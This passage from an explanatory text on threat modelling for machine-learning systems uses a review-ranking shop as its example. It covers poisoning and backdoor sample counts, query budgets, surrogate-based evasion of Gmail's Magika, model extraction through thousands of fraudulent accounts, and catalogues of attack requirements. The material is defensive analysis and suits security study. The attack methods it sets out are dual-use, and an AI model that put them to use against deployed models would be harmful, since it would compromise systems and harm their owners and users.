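Attacks on a particular group of inputs fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues report that these attacks need a number of poisoned samples proportional to the size of the group. If these results carry over to the shop, a rival platform that wants to scramble the whole ranking needs more poisoned samples as the shop grows, and a seller who wants to sink all praise for kettles needs more as the number of kettle reviews grows. A false buyer with a secret trigger word would not need more in either case.

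It is uncertain whether they carry over, since a model that scores reviews may be much smaller than these language models. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) covers simple classifiers, such as logistic regression and random forests, with 5% to 20% of the training images poisoned. Backdoors worked at least 96.67% of the time in every condition, even at 5%, so the results don't show the smallest share an attacker would need.

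Poisoned data also has to get into the training set. For models that learn from molecules, *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) introduces an effective poisoning rate, the fraction of attempted poisoned records that pass a chemical validity check. A shop can estimate the same rate for its fake-review filter. If the filter removes four in five fake reviews, a buyer who needs 250 in the training set has to submit about 1,250.

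### The query budget

For model extraction and black-box evasion, the quantity that matters is the query budget. This is the number of inputs an attacker can submit before someone notices or stops them, or before the cost becomes too high. Zhao and colleagues express the attacker's problem as choosing the most informative set of queries Q that fits within a budget B:

Q* = argmax I(Q; M), over all Q with |Q| ≤ B

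An attacker who can make only a few queries can partly make up for this by choosing queries that reveal more about the target model.

The number of queries an attacker needs varies widely between attacks. By the estimate above, a logistic regression model with 200 weights can be copied with 200 to 800 queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box evasion techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues copied neural image classifiers without any real images, and allowed 1.2 million queries for handwritten digits and 10 million for a harder set of photographs. A cap of 10,000 queries would rule out copying image classifiers this way but still allow ten or more attempts at evasion.

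A query cap usually applies to a single account, and an attacker can have many accounts. Nguyen and colleagues expected attackers to get round rate limits this way, and a recent case supports this. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, so that they could train their own models on the answers. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a cap of 1,000 per account would not have restricted the average account. It is more useful to estimate the attacker's query budget by multiplying the queries one account can make by the number of accounts the threat actor could plausibly run.

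In the shop, every query is a published review. If the shop accepts reviews only from buyers of the product, and its cheapest product costs £5, a thousand queries cost at least £5,000 and leave a thousand reviews for moderators to find. Studying the order of other people's reviews uses none of the budget.

### What practitioners allow

The most detailed evidence on how often deployed systems grant these capabilities comes from *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. They were recruited between April and July 2023, and each answered for one project of their choice. Just over half had models in production.

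In 32.8% of cases, third parties could send queries and see the outputs but couldn't access the training data or the model's parameters. In 25.1%, they had no access at all. In 7.4%, they could send queries but couldn't see the outputs, and in only 1.8% could they access everything. These are percentages of the whole sample, including the 68 people who skipped at least one of the relevant questions. Excluding those people raises the two largest groups to about 44% and 34%.

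Grosse and colleagues counted how many systems met the access conditions for each attack. Third parties could access the training data in 6.6% of cases, which is enough for poisoning. Backdoors also require access to the model's inputs, and 4.7% of systems met both conditions. White-box evasion, which uses full knowledge of the model, was possible in 4.1%. Attacks that rely on queries and outputs were possible much more often, at 34.6% for black-box evasion, 35.3% for model extraction and 37.3% for membership inference. Meeting these conditions doesn't make a system vulnerable, since the count doesn't account for defences or the resources an attack takes. It also includes a few pointless attacks, such as model extraction in the 4.1% of cases where third parties could take the model itself.

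Grosse and colleagues also compared the quantities that research papers assume with those practitioners reported. For training data, they used the share from public sources as a stand-in for the share an attacker could alter.

| Share of training data altered | Poisoning papers | Backdoor papers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | under 10.7% |
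| Over 30% | 3 | – | under 30.3% |

Another 20.7% gave no answer. The last two figures for respondents are rough upper limits because the answer options didn't match the papers' ranges. Grosse and colleagues conclude that papers concentrate on a middle range that is rare in practice. This may be partly an artefact, since the printed questionnaire offers no option between 15% and 25%.

The stand-in also overestimates what the attacker can change, since an attacker can rarely alter everything in a public source. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. A small share can still be enough for a backdoor. In a training set of 100,000 examples, 1% is 1,000 examples, about as many as the backdoors in *SilentCall* needed.

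The comparison of query budgets looks like this:

| Queries | Black-box evasion papers | Extraction papers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100–1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000–100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | – | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |

The remaining 19.1% didn't answer. An attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million, so the table's rows should be added up from the bottom. An attack that needs 1,000 queries then fits the budgets of at least 24.1% of the systems, and one that needs 100,000 still fits 16.7%. Even an attack that needs fewer than 100 fits at most 44.4%. Grosse and colleagues call the papers' budgets impractical because most fall in ranges that few respondents chose, but by this count the published attacks are closer to practice than the table suggests, mainly because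 so many owners set no limit. Grosse and colleagues point out that owners can easily add one, so they advise against basing a security assessment on this setting.

### Public data and borrowed models

The low figure for open training data leaves out some indirect routes to the data. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, about 42% still took at least 1% of it from public sources, and 10% took more than three quarters. An attacker who can't change the final dataset directly could alter a web page that feeds into it. Respondents with more AI experience, and those with more mature AI projects, tended to use less public data.

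Models and code often come from third parties too. Of all respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned a third-party model, and only 24.3% used no third-party models. The supplier of such a model could have planted a backdoor in it without access to the owner's data. Most respondents (88.8%) also used open-source code. The shop's scoring model could contain a backdoor if it was built on someone else's language model, even with a closed training set of staff-rated reviews. A false buyer is unlikely to have tampered with that language model, but its supplier could have, and a risk profile that lists only the buyer would omit this threat.

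### How far to trust the survey

Respondents reported on their own systems and could give educated guesses for quantities. The sample leans towards Europe and includes only English speakers. Grosse and colleagues estimate a margin of error of around 6%, so the figures of 4% or 5% for backdoors and white-box evasion show little more than that such systems are uncommon. They also asked whether data was "accessible" without distinguishing read access from write access, so some of the 6.6% with open training data may have published a dataset that outsiders can't change.

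No later survey seems to have repeated the access questions. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) asks practitioners about their concerns and whether they have encountered vulnerabilities in their projects. The access figures therefore still describe 2023, and Grosse and colleagues expected usage to change.

The survey separates access for anyone from controlled access within a company, and it counts clients along with employees in the second group. A prediction service open only to paying customers could therefore count as closed to third parties. This means the survey's figures could leave out the access used by attackers who are customers, such as the shop's false buyer, who has an ordinary customer account.

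## What the attacker knows

The false buyer can post reviews and see where the shop ranks them. The buyer's chance of pushing fake praise to the top also depends on what they know about the scoring model. The owner can only guess how much the buyer knows, and researchers disagree about what to assume. Some recommend testing against an attacker who knows everything. Others reply that real attackers know little, seldom try to learn more, and often succeed anyway.

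### White-box, grey-box and black-box

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the model's architecture and its hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training, such as the number of layers). This category also includes attackers who know the owner's defences and adapt to them. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works but may be able to send it queries. Grey-box attackers fall anywhere in between.

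White-box attackers have a great practical advantage because they can use the model's parameters to compute exact gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input feature, that shows how a small change to that feature would affect the model's error. Attackers without the parameters have to estimate the gradient from many queries or do without it.

Three labels are too few because attackers with the same label can differ greatly. One grey-box attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters, and another knows the parameters but not the training data. Only the second can compute the model's gradients. "Black-box" is also imprecise. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) cite one paper whose black-box attacker knows all the features the model uses and another whose black-box attacker sees only the raw data. They also describe a commercial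 malware detector whose architecture is public but whose training data is private. Some of its features are known, such as the system calls a program makes, and others are undisclosed, such as a program's reputation score. The label "grey-box" would leave out most of these details.

### The FAIL model

Suciu and colleagues replace the labels with four dimensions: features, algorithms, instances and leverage. For an input x with features x₁, x₂ and so on, they define:

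- Features: R = {xᵢ : the attacker can read xᵢ}
- Algorithm: A′, the learning algorithm that the attacker uses in place of the real one, A
- Instances: S′, the labelled training examples available to the attacker
- Leverage: W = {xᵢ : the attacker can change xᵢ}

Each dimension has questions that an owner can answer. In the last column of the table, we assume that the shop's model uses some account data as well as the text of a review.

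| Dimension | Questions for the owner | The false buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Which features could stay secret? Can the attacker see their exact values? | Sees the text, but not how the shop rates an account |
| Algorithm | Are the type of algorithm, the training method and the parameters secret? | Can guess that the shop uses a language model |
| Instances | Does the attacker know all or part of the training set, or enough similar data to train a good model? | Can collect published reviews, but not rejected ones |
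| Leverage | Which features can the attacker change, and with what side effects? | Can rewrite the text, but can't quickly age an account |

Leverage, the ability to change features, is a capability rather than a kind of knowledge, but Suciu and colleagues include it because it limits what an attacker can do with knowledge. Features that the attacker can't change may cancel out the effect of those they can. Changing one feature can also change others. For example, a buyer who adds persuasive phrases to a review lengthens it, and the added length may make the model's output more or less favorable.

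Besides the four dimensions, an owner should record whether the attacker knows about the defences and the rest of the system, such as a spam filter that removes reviews before the model scores them.

Suciu and colleagues tested which gaps in an attacker's knowledge matter by running an existing evasion attack on a neural network that recognises handwritten digits, with 100 attempts under each condition. The attacker prepared each attack on their own model, so the researchers could compare how often the attacks succeeded against that model and against the real one.

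| Limit on the attacker | Fooled the attacker's model | Fooled the real model |
|---|---|---|
| None (white-box) | 80% | 80% |
| 32% of features unknown | 67% | 3% |
| 62% of features unknown | 86% | 7% |
| Network with one layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| Network with narrower layers | 82% | 20% |
| 70% of the training images known | 93% | 18% |
| Can change 18% of the image | 80% | 4% |
| Can change 41% of the image | 80% | 34% |
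| Can change 62% of the image | 80% | 80% |

Attackers who knew less had weaker attacks and overestimated how well they worked. An attacker unaware of about a third of the features would have expected two in three attempts to succeed, but only about one in thirty did. This matters for the shop, where a failed attempt wastes a purchase and may draw a moderator's attention.

An earlier study of the same attack reported higher success, above 80%, against a model that the attacker couldn't see. Suciu and colleagues attribute the difference to how that study generated the attacker's training data, which produced a closer copy of the target model.

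Hiding features doesn't stop every attack either. The researchers also tested a targeted poisoning attack of their own design on a classifier of everyday objects. It succeeded 70% of the time with full knowledge and 71% with two thirds of the features unknown. Against a detector of Android malware, the same kind of attack succeeded 50% of the time with full knowledge but at most 12% when features were missing. An owner who relies on secret features therefore needs to test whether hiding them works for each attack and each system.

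### Practising on a surrogate

The attackers in these experiments used a surrogate, a stand-in for the real model. The method has four steps:

1. Collect data that resemble the target's training data.
2. Train a surrogate g to do the same job as the target f.
3. Alter an input until the surrogate gets it wrong, using the surrogate's gradients.
4. Submit the altered input to f.

For an input x with correct answer y, the third step looks for the change δ that most increases the surrogate's loss:

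δ* = argmax ℓ(g(x + δ), y), over all changes δ that the attacker can make

The attack transfers if x + δ* also fools f. This tends to happen when the two models' gradients point in similar directions, because a change that raises one model's error then raises the other's. Models trained for the same task on similar data often have aligned gradients, even though their parameters differ.

An attacker can train the surrogate on the target's answers, which is a form of model extraction, or on independent data. With independent data, the owner sees nothing until the fourth step, so a query cap offers no protection. For example, the false buyer could use reviews from another shop and ask friends to grade them.

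Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, measured how well attacks prepared on a surrogate work against a system in daily use. Gmail used a neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had also published the model. With the real parameters, the researchers could make Magika misidentify about 90% of files by altering a few bytes. They then supposed that Google had kept its own copy secret and published one trained from a different random starting point. Attacks prepared on a single such surrogate succeeded against the secret copy 35% of the time.

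More surrogates closed most of the gap. In this version the attacker looks for one change that fools all N surrogates at once, by maximising their average loss:

(1/N) Σⱼ ℓ(gⱼ(x + δ), y)

A change that works on many models is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one model. As the number of surrogate models grew, the success rate approached the white-box rate. Changing the architecture or the way the model reads a file increased the computation the attack needed, but an attacker with enough computing power could again exceed 90% success. Secrecy about the model mainly raised the computing power required, so it might stop an attacker who lacked that power.

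### How outsiders learn more

An attacker can use queries to learn how a system works. In one experiment on Magika, the attacker knew the general method for selecting parts of a file but not the exact settings. By sending test files and observing the results, the attacker narrowed down the settings and then needed fewer surrogates.

Attackers can often learn about a system more easily from published material. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The techniques MITRE (2026) lists include searching technical databases and a victim's own websites, acquiring public models and data, discovering which family of models the target belongs to, and building a proxy model. MITRE warns that company blogs often contain more practical detail than research papers, such as which software frameworks an organisation uses. If the shop's engineers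 write a post about their new ranking model, the false buyer may learn which language model it is built on.

The base model's name could be very useful to an attacker. Owners often fine-tune a third party's model, and anyone can download many of these models. An attacker who fine-tunes the same base model on similar reviews gets a surrogate with the target's architecture and much of the same training. That attacker is no longer black-box, even if the shop has never published any code.

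If the owner publishes the weights, or uses someone else's published model unchanged, the attacker has white-box knowledge of the model from the start. Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail ran the public version of Magika. With Google's permission, they confirmed this by sending several files through Gmail, so they knew the model's exact parameters.

### The case for assuming the worst

Many researchers respond to all this by assuming that the attacker knows everything. Their argument has three premises:

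1. Secrets leak, so a defence shouldn't depend on them.
2. Weak attacks make a defence look better than it is.
3. If the system withstands the best-informed attacker, it also withstands the others.

If these are true, an owner should test against white-box attacks.

Besides blogs and published weights, the evidence for the first premise includes an incident at Clearview AI, which sells a face recognition tool to law enforcement agencies. The company kept its source code in a password-protected repository. According to PromptRiskDB's *ClearviewAI Misconfiguration*, a copy of an ATLAS record, a configuration error let anyone register an account, and an outside researcher used this to access the code.

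*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) supports the second premise. Some defences make it hard to compute a useful gradient, so standard attacks fail, but inputs that fool the model still exist. The paper develops three techniques for finding them and circumvents seven of the nine defences it tests from those accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The defences' original tests had not revealed these weaknesses, which the paper exposed within months.

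The third premise follows from a short argument. Let S(K) be the success rate of the best possible attack by someone with knowledge K. If one attacker knows everything that another knows and more, then:

K₁ ⊆ K₂ implies S(K₁) ≤ S(K₂)

The better-informed attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge and run the other's attack. This assumes that both have the same access and budget.

A test, however, measures the success of one particular attack, which may be lower than S(K). Suciu and colleagues found cases where their poisoning attack did slightly better with less knowledge, and concluded that success may not always rise with knowledge. The differences were small enough to be chance, but the caution is justified. A white-box test that fails to break a model doesn't prove that no attacker can. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine learning algorithms lack the kind of security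 proofs found in cryptography, and that most defences are adopted because they seem to work.

### The case for realistic assumptions

The opposing argument is that making a model robust can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Developers often use adversarial training, in which they generate attacks during training and teach the model to answer them correctly. When Nasr and colleagues tried this on Magika, accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% with training against changes of up to 10 bytes, and to below 90% with 15 bytes. At that rate, a service that scans billions of emails would misidentify a great many innocent files. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) also cites the up-front cost of training and argues that adversarial attacks are improbable in most business settings.

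Suppose a white-box attack on the shop has a 1% chance of happening in a given year and would cost £50,000. A defence that always stopped the attack would save £500 a year on average, so the shop shouldn't pay £5,000 a year for it.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics, and that practitioners have therefore given adversarial machine learning a low priority. An attacker with limited resources and several ways to reach a goal will choose the easiest. If the false buyer can get to the top by copying the style of last week's winning review, a defence against gradient-based attacks won't stop them.

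The researchers looked for counterexamples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from gradient calculations. In their phishing-page study, mentioned earlier, attackers relied on simple image edits. Most of the pages that confused the detector in July 2022 were unlike anything in its training data.

In a 2021 anti-phishing challenge, participants tried to evade a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted their solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on optimisation. A criminal who pays for working hours might prefer the third-place team's attack, even though it used more queries. Apruzzese and colleagues found that researchers rarely consider such costs. Of 88 papers on adversarial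 machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort.

An attacker who knows the model may also not know the system around it. Facebook's spam detection, another of their cases, combines machine learning with other methods in several layers. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and the attacker doesn't see the result immediately. Even an attacker with a perfect copy of the neural network in the last layer would still have to get past the other layers.

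The realistic view has many supporters in network intrusion detection, which looks for attacks in computer traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders don't have a deployed detector's gradients and can't query it, and that the features of network traffic constrain each other too tightly to be changed freely. It considers the most practical attack to be blind changes, which need no knowledge or queries. Both this paper and *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cite Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no known attacker has used gradients, so they don't add independent evidence for it.

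### What recorded incidents show

ATLAS is one of the few places to check these claims against recorded cases. In September 2025 it contained 33 case studies and 66 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). In that release, MITRE also began grading techniques by the evidence behind them. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter the catalogue by these grades and that the collaboration has produced more than 20 new case studies.

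Many of the cases are exercises. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* describes how researchers got malicious files past a commercial malware detector by adding a string of text to the end of them. In PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, MITRE's own testers fooled a commercial face identification service by combining ordinary intrusion techniques, such as finding valid accounts, with attacks specific to machine learning. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the biometrics company iProov tested identity checks with widely available face-swap tools and virtual camera software, and that its team completed verification under a false identity.

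Criminals have also caused large losses. In one case MITRE cites, an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system cost more than $77 million, so even a rare attack can deserve attention.

These records can't show how common each kind of attack is. According to MITRE's early *Case Studies Page*, its compilers chose cases to cover a range of attacks, attackers and systems, so the proportions reflect their choices. The label "incident" can also mislead. The Clearview case has that label, although the person who got in was a security researcher.

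Studies of the same records can also count different things. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) draws 60 attack scenarios from the AI Incident Database, where Apruzzese and colleagues found no gradient attacks. Both results can be correct, since people can attack a model without computing anything. Survey findings can also differ without conflicting. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) concludes that security incidents involving machine learning are less common than ordinary security incidents, while Appel reports that machine learning incidents are much more frequent than many practitioners realise.

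### How each side answers the other

Those who assume the worst can reply that nobody has looked in the right place. The phishing study examined pages that the detector was unsure about. A good gradient attack would make the detector confidently wrong, so the page would never have reached the analysts. Incident databases depend on someone noticing an attack and working out how it was done. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this at the end of their slides, where they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

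The easiest route can also change. Nasr and colleagues accept that gradient attacks have rarely been the easiest option, but present Gmail as an exception. Writing malware that hides its behaviour from a specialised scanner takes skill and labour, whereas researchers used standard published methods to mislead the model that chooses the scanner. No criminal is known to have done this, but the demonstration shows that an owner can't assume gradient attacks are always harder than the alternatives.

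There are also good arguments for assuming realistic limits on what the attacker knows. Some secrets leak, but an owner can keep a small one and replace it if necessary, as banks do with encryption keys. Nasr and colleagues built such a defence for Magika, which scrambles each input with a secret key before it reaches a model trained on scrambled inputs. They tested it against an attacker who knew the method but not the key and trained 512 surrogates with other keys. The attacker's success rate fell to about 20%, even with far larger changes to each file. Google put the defence into Gmail. An attacker who could query the protected model directly would do better, and one with the key could still succeed.

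That experiment also weakens the second premise of the worst-case argument, because it separates an attacker's knowledge from their strength. The 2018 defences failed because their designers had tested them with poor attacks. An owner can avoid the same mistake by testing against a skilled, well-funded attacker who lacks a particular secret.

As for the third premise, a bound helps only if it is low. Nasr and colleagues could eventually fool every undefended model they tried. The resulting bound, a success rate of at most 100%, covers every weaker attacker but doesn't help a designer decide which of them to worry about. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) instead recommends the work factor, a computer security standard that dates from 1975. Since perfect security is usually impossible, a designer should aim to make attackers spend disproportionately more than defenders.

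### Measuring with one assumption and prioritising with another

One way to settle the dispute is for the owner to assume worst-case knowledge when measuring how robust a model is, and realistic knowledge when deciding which attacks to deal with first. Vassilev and colleagues come close to this when they justify white-box attacks as a way to test worst cases and evaluate defences, but call black-box attacks the most practical.

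Suciu and colleagues' results show why one assumption about the attacker's knowledge can't serve both purposes. With full knowledge, their evasion attack succeeded 80% of the time and their poisoning attack 70%, so evasion looks like the greater danger. With about a third of the features unknown, evasion fell to 3% and poisoning only to 63%. The two attacks targeted different image classifiers, so this isn't a strict comparison, but an owner who ranked them by their full-knowledge results could easily get the order wrong.

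The division works for the shop as long as the threat actor is the false buyer and the model is private. It fails when the realistic attacker already has worst-case knowledge. Anyone can study a model with public weights, so a white-box attack on Magika was a realistic threat as well as a benchmark. The same applies to insiders, whom Tidjon and Khomh describe as trusted members of the organisation, such as employees. An engineer who trained the scoring model could tell sellers exactly which phrases it rewards. The engineer would still know this after the shop closed their account, and the knowledge would remain useful until the shop changed the model substantially.

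An attacker with full knowledge of the system won't necessarily use a sophisticated attack. An engineer who can still edit the ranking directly doesn't need to craft a review to change it. The system's owner has to compare all the routes open to that person, including those that don't involve machine learning.

A worst-case test can also underestimate a good defence. If testers have the secret key, the protection that Google added to Gmail will appear nearly useless, although it greatly reduced the success of attackers without the key. A report would be more informative if it gave results for both kinds of attacker and stated which secrets the defence relies on, who holds them and how quickly the owner could replace them.

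Finally, attackers can use other people's knowledge. The researchers who bypassed Cylance's detector had to study it first, but anyone who obtained their string could have added it to a file without understanding why it worked. If an expert worked out a sentence that lifts any review to the top of the shop's page and sold it to sellers, they could attack the model as effectively as the expert without knowing anything about it.

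## Deriving the attack classes from a profile

The shop's owner has stated which attacker goals they fear, what the false buyer can reach and change, and what the buyer knows. To turn these answers into a list of attack classes, the owner needs a catalogue of what each attack requires and a rule for comparing those requirements with the threat actor. Researchers have published several catalogues, which differ on some attacks that matter to the shop.

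### The selection rule

A requirement set is a group of capabilities and pieces of knowledge that together are enough for one variant of an attack. Many attacks have more than one requirement set. For example, someone who can alter an input can attempt evasion if they either know the model's parameters or can see its answers to many attempts.

Let P be everything the threat actor can do and knows, and let R₁, R₂ and so on be the requirement sets of an attack. The attack is available to the actor if:

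Rᵢ ⊆ P, for at least one i

An attack is relevant if it serves a goal that the owner fears, or if it supplies something that another relevant attack needs. The owner should consider every attack that is both available and relevant. This rule summarizes what the published tables imply, but the papers they come from don't state it in this form.

One attack can give the actor access or knowledge that makes another possible, so the owner has to apply the rule repeatedly:

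1. List everything the actor can do and knows. This is P.
2. Find the attacks with at least one requirement set inside P. Add to P whatever those attacks would give the actor, and repeat until P stops growing.
3. Mark the available attacks that serve a feared goal.
4. Mark the available attacks that supply something a marked attack needs, and repeat until there are no new marks.

The marked attacks form the list.

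Giving the actor more access never removes an attack from it. If P′ contains everything in P and more, then:

Rᵢ ⊆ P and P ⊆ P′ imply Rᵢ ⊆ P′

Every attack that was available or marked therefore stays that way. An owner who assumes too much access gets a longer list but doesn't miss any attack in the catalogue.

This holds only if no attack requires the attacker to lack a capability. Vassilev and colleagues link a lack of control over labels to clean-label poisoning, in which someone else labels the poisoned examples. If an owner listed "can't set labels" as a requirement for that attack, an attacker who gained control of the labels would seem unable to carry it out. The actual requirement is control of training data, and an attacker who also controls the labels can leave them unchanged.

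More access can make an attack pointless. Grosse and colleagues regard model extraction as superseded when outsiders can already take the model, and membership inference as obsolete when the training data are public. Marking such attacks as superseded is better than deleting them, because they become relevant again if the owner withdraws the access.

An owner who first crosses out every attack that doesn't directly serve a feared goal will wrongly discard attacks that are intermediate steps toward one. Vassilev and colleagues classify model extraction under privacy, so an owner who feared only integrity violations would cross it out, even though a copy of the scoring model would help a false buyer manipulate the ranking.

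### Two published catalogues

Vassilev and colleagues arrange attacks on predictive systems in a diagram with three circles, one for each property an attacker might violate. The diagram surrounds each circle with the capabilities that allow that violation, and lines connect these capabilities to attack classes. An owner can start with the property they fear an attacker will violate and follow the lines to the relevant attack classes.

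| Property | What the attacker controls | Attack classes |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Training data | Data poisoning |
| Availability | Model parameters | Model poisoning |
| Availability | Queries | Energy-latency attack |
| Integrity | Training data | Targeted poisoning |
| Integrity | Training data and deployed inputs | Backdoor |
| Integrity | Source code | Backdoor |
| Integrity | Model parameters | Model poisoning |
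| Integrity | Deployed inputs | Evasion |
| Integrity | Queries | Black-box evasion |
| Privacy | Queries | Model extraction, data reconstruction, membership inference, property inference |

Under both availability and integrity, the diagram also has clean-label versions of poisoning for attackers who can't set labels.

Grosse and colleagues start from the attack instead. They took the six most studied attacks, split two of them into variants, and recorded what each one always or sometimes requires. In the version below, "inputs" are the data that reach the deployed model.

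| Attack | Attacker must know | Attacker must be able to | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning of examples | Training data; sometimes parameters | Alter training examples; sometimes labels | Availability |
| Poisoning of labels only | Training data; sometimes parameters | Alter labels | Availability |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs; sometimes parameters | Alter training examples and inputs; sometimes labels | Integrity |
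| White-box evasion | Inputs and parameters | Alter inputs | Integrity |
| Black-box evasion | Inputs | Alter inputs; sometimes see outputs | Integrity |
| Model extraction | Sometimes inputs | See outputs; sometimes alter inputs | Confidentiality |
| Membership inference | Inputs | See outputs; sometimes alter inputs | Confidentiality |
| Attribute inference | Parameters | – | Confidentiality |

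"Sometimes" means that an attack's requirements differ between its variants, which the table doesn't list separately. To copy a model, for example, an attacker must see its outputs, and sometimes must also know what typical inputs look like or be able to choose the inputs. The table doesn't show whether an attacker who can do neither could still succeed. To settle such questions, the owner would have to consult the papers on each attack.

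### Where the catalogues disagree

The most important disagreement for the shop is about poisoning. Grosse and colleagues assign it only to availability, while Vassilev and colleagues also list targeted poisoning under integrity. An owner who feared wrong scores for particular reviews and relied on the requirement table would consider backdoors but no other form of poisoning. The owner would then overlook the possibility that a rival could train the model to give low scores to honest praise for one kettle.

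Part of the difference is in the names. Grosse and colleagues mention "triggerless backdoors", which affect a small group of unaltered inputs and need access only to the training data. Ten of the 32 backdoor papers they discuss assume this kind of access. However, their table lists backdoors as attacks that require altering inputs after deployment, so triggerless backdoors don't fit that row.

The catalogues also differ on property inference. Vassilev and colleagues list it among the attacks that need only queries. Grosse and colleagues require the model's parameters, because the attacks they consider feed those parameters to a second model trained to recognise the property. An owner who keeps the model's parameters private would therefore exclude the attack under one catalogue and include it under the other. Grosse and colleagues also use "attribute inference" and "property inference" for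 the same row, whereas Vassilev and colleagues distinguish between a sensitive attribute of one record and a property of the whole dataset.

A third difference is the role of knowledge. The diagram shows only capabilities, and Vassilev and colleagues treat knowledge as a separate dimension. Grosse and colleagues require an attacker who poisons examples to both know and alter the training data. A false buyer who can add reviews to a training set but can't read the rest of it would meet only the diagram's condition. But Grosse and colleagues add that rough knowledge of the data is sometimes enough, and a buyer can get that from the shop's public pages.

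The requirement table also has no rows for energy-latency attacks, model poisoning or attacks through source code. The surrounding text mentions that someone could supply a model that already contains a backdoor, but an owner who used only the table would miss this threat.

Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture*, found similar inconsistency among frameworks from NIST, MITRE, Microsoft and others. They describe each framework as a separate initiative that takes considerable expertise in machine learning security to apply, and say such expertise is scarce. An owner without an expert to settle a disagreement should keep the attack if either catalogue makes it available, because a wrongly excluded attack may go unnoticed until someone carries it out, while a wrongly included one takes some extra time.

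### Deriving access from a network

Both catalogues take the actor's access as given. An owner who answers that outsiders can't alter the training data would therefore rule out poisoning, even though an outsider may be able to break into the database that holds the data. Vassilev and colleagues' diagram leaves out such intrusions.

Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, connect the two kinds of attack. They extended MulVAL, an open-source tool that builds attack graphs, diagrams of the steps an intruder could take through a computer network. Earlier versions described each machine by its software, services and file permissions. They could not record that a file contains a model's training data, although tampering with that file can change the model's decisions elsewhere in the network.

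The researchers listed 15 components of a working machine learning system, 11 kinds of access, eight kinds of knowledge, three goals and 21 attack techniques. They then wrote these as facts and rules. A fact is a basic statement about the system, such as which dataset a model learns from or which machines a firewall lets through. A rule derives a new statement from others. In simplified form, their rule for black-box evasion is:

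evade(A, M) ← malicious(A), model(M), weakToEvasion(M), seesDecisions(A, M), knowsTask(A, M)

The arrow means "if" and the commas mean "and". Actor A can evade model M if A is malicious, M exists, M is vulnerable to evasion, A can query M and see its decisions, and A knows what M is for. Each rule corresponds to one requirement set. If two rules lead to the same conclusion, the actor needs to satisfy only one of them.

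The tool doesn't test the model, so someone has to enter the model's weakness to evasion as a fact. According to Vassilev and colleagues, inputs that fool models are widespread across architectures and applications, so a cautious owner would assume the weakness exists unless tests showed otherwise.

Bitton and colleagues' rule for poisoning using a surrogate model has ten conditions. Five let the attacker prepare the poison on the surrogate: the attacker is malicious, the target model exists, attacks transfer to it from other models, the attacker knows its task, and the attacker has similar data. Four let the poison take effect: the target model is vulnerable to poisoning, the attacker can write to the training data, the attacker can write to the labels, and the owner keeps retraining the model. The last is limited query access, which lets the attacker submit the input that the poisoned model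 will get wrong.

Neither of the other catalogues lists retraining as a condition. Including it makes sense, since altered data can't affect a model that has finished learning. But the condition is slightly too strict, because it excludes a shop that plans to train its first model next month. That model would still learn from fake reviews already on the shop's site.

The rules for access and knowledge link ordinary intrusions to attacks on a model. An actor who can read a model's file has access to the model, and an actor with access to the model has knowledge of it. A break-in can therefore give an actor the access and knowledge that an attack on the model requires. If the model is public, everyone already has that knowledge.

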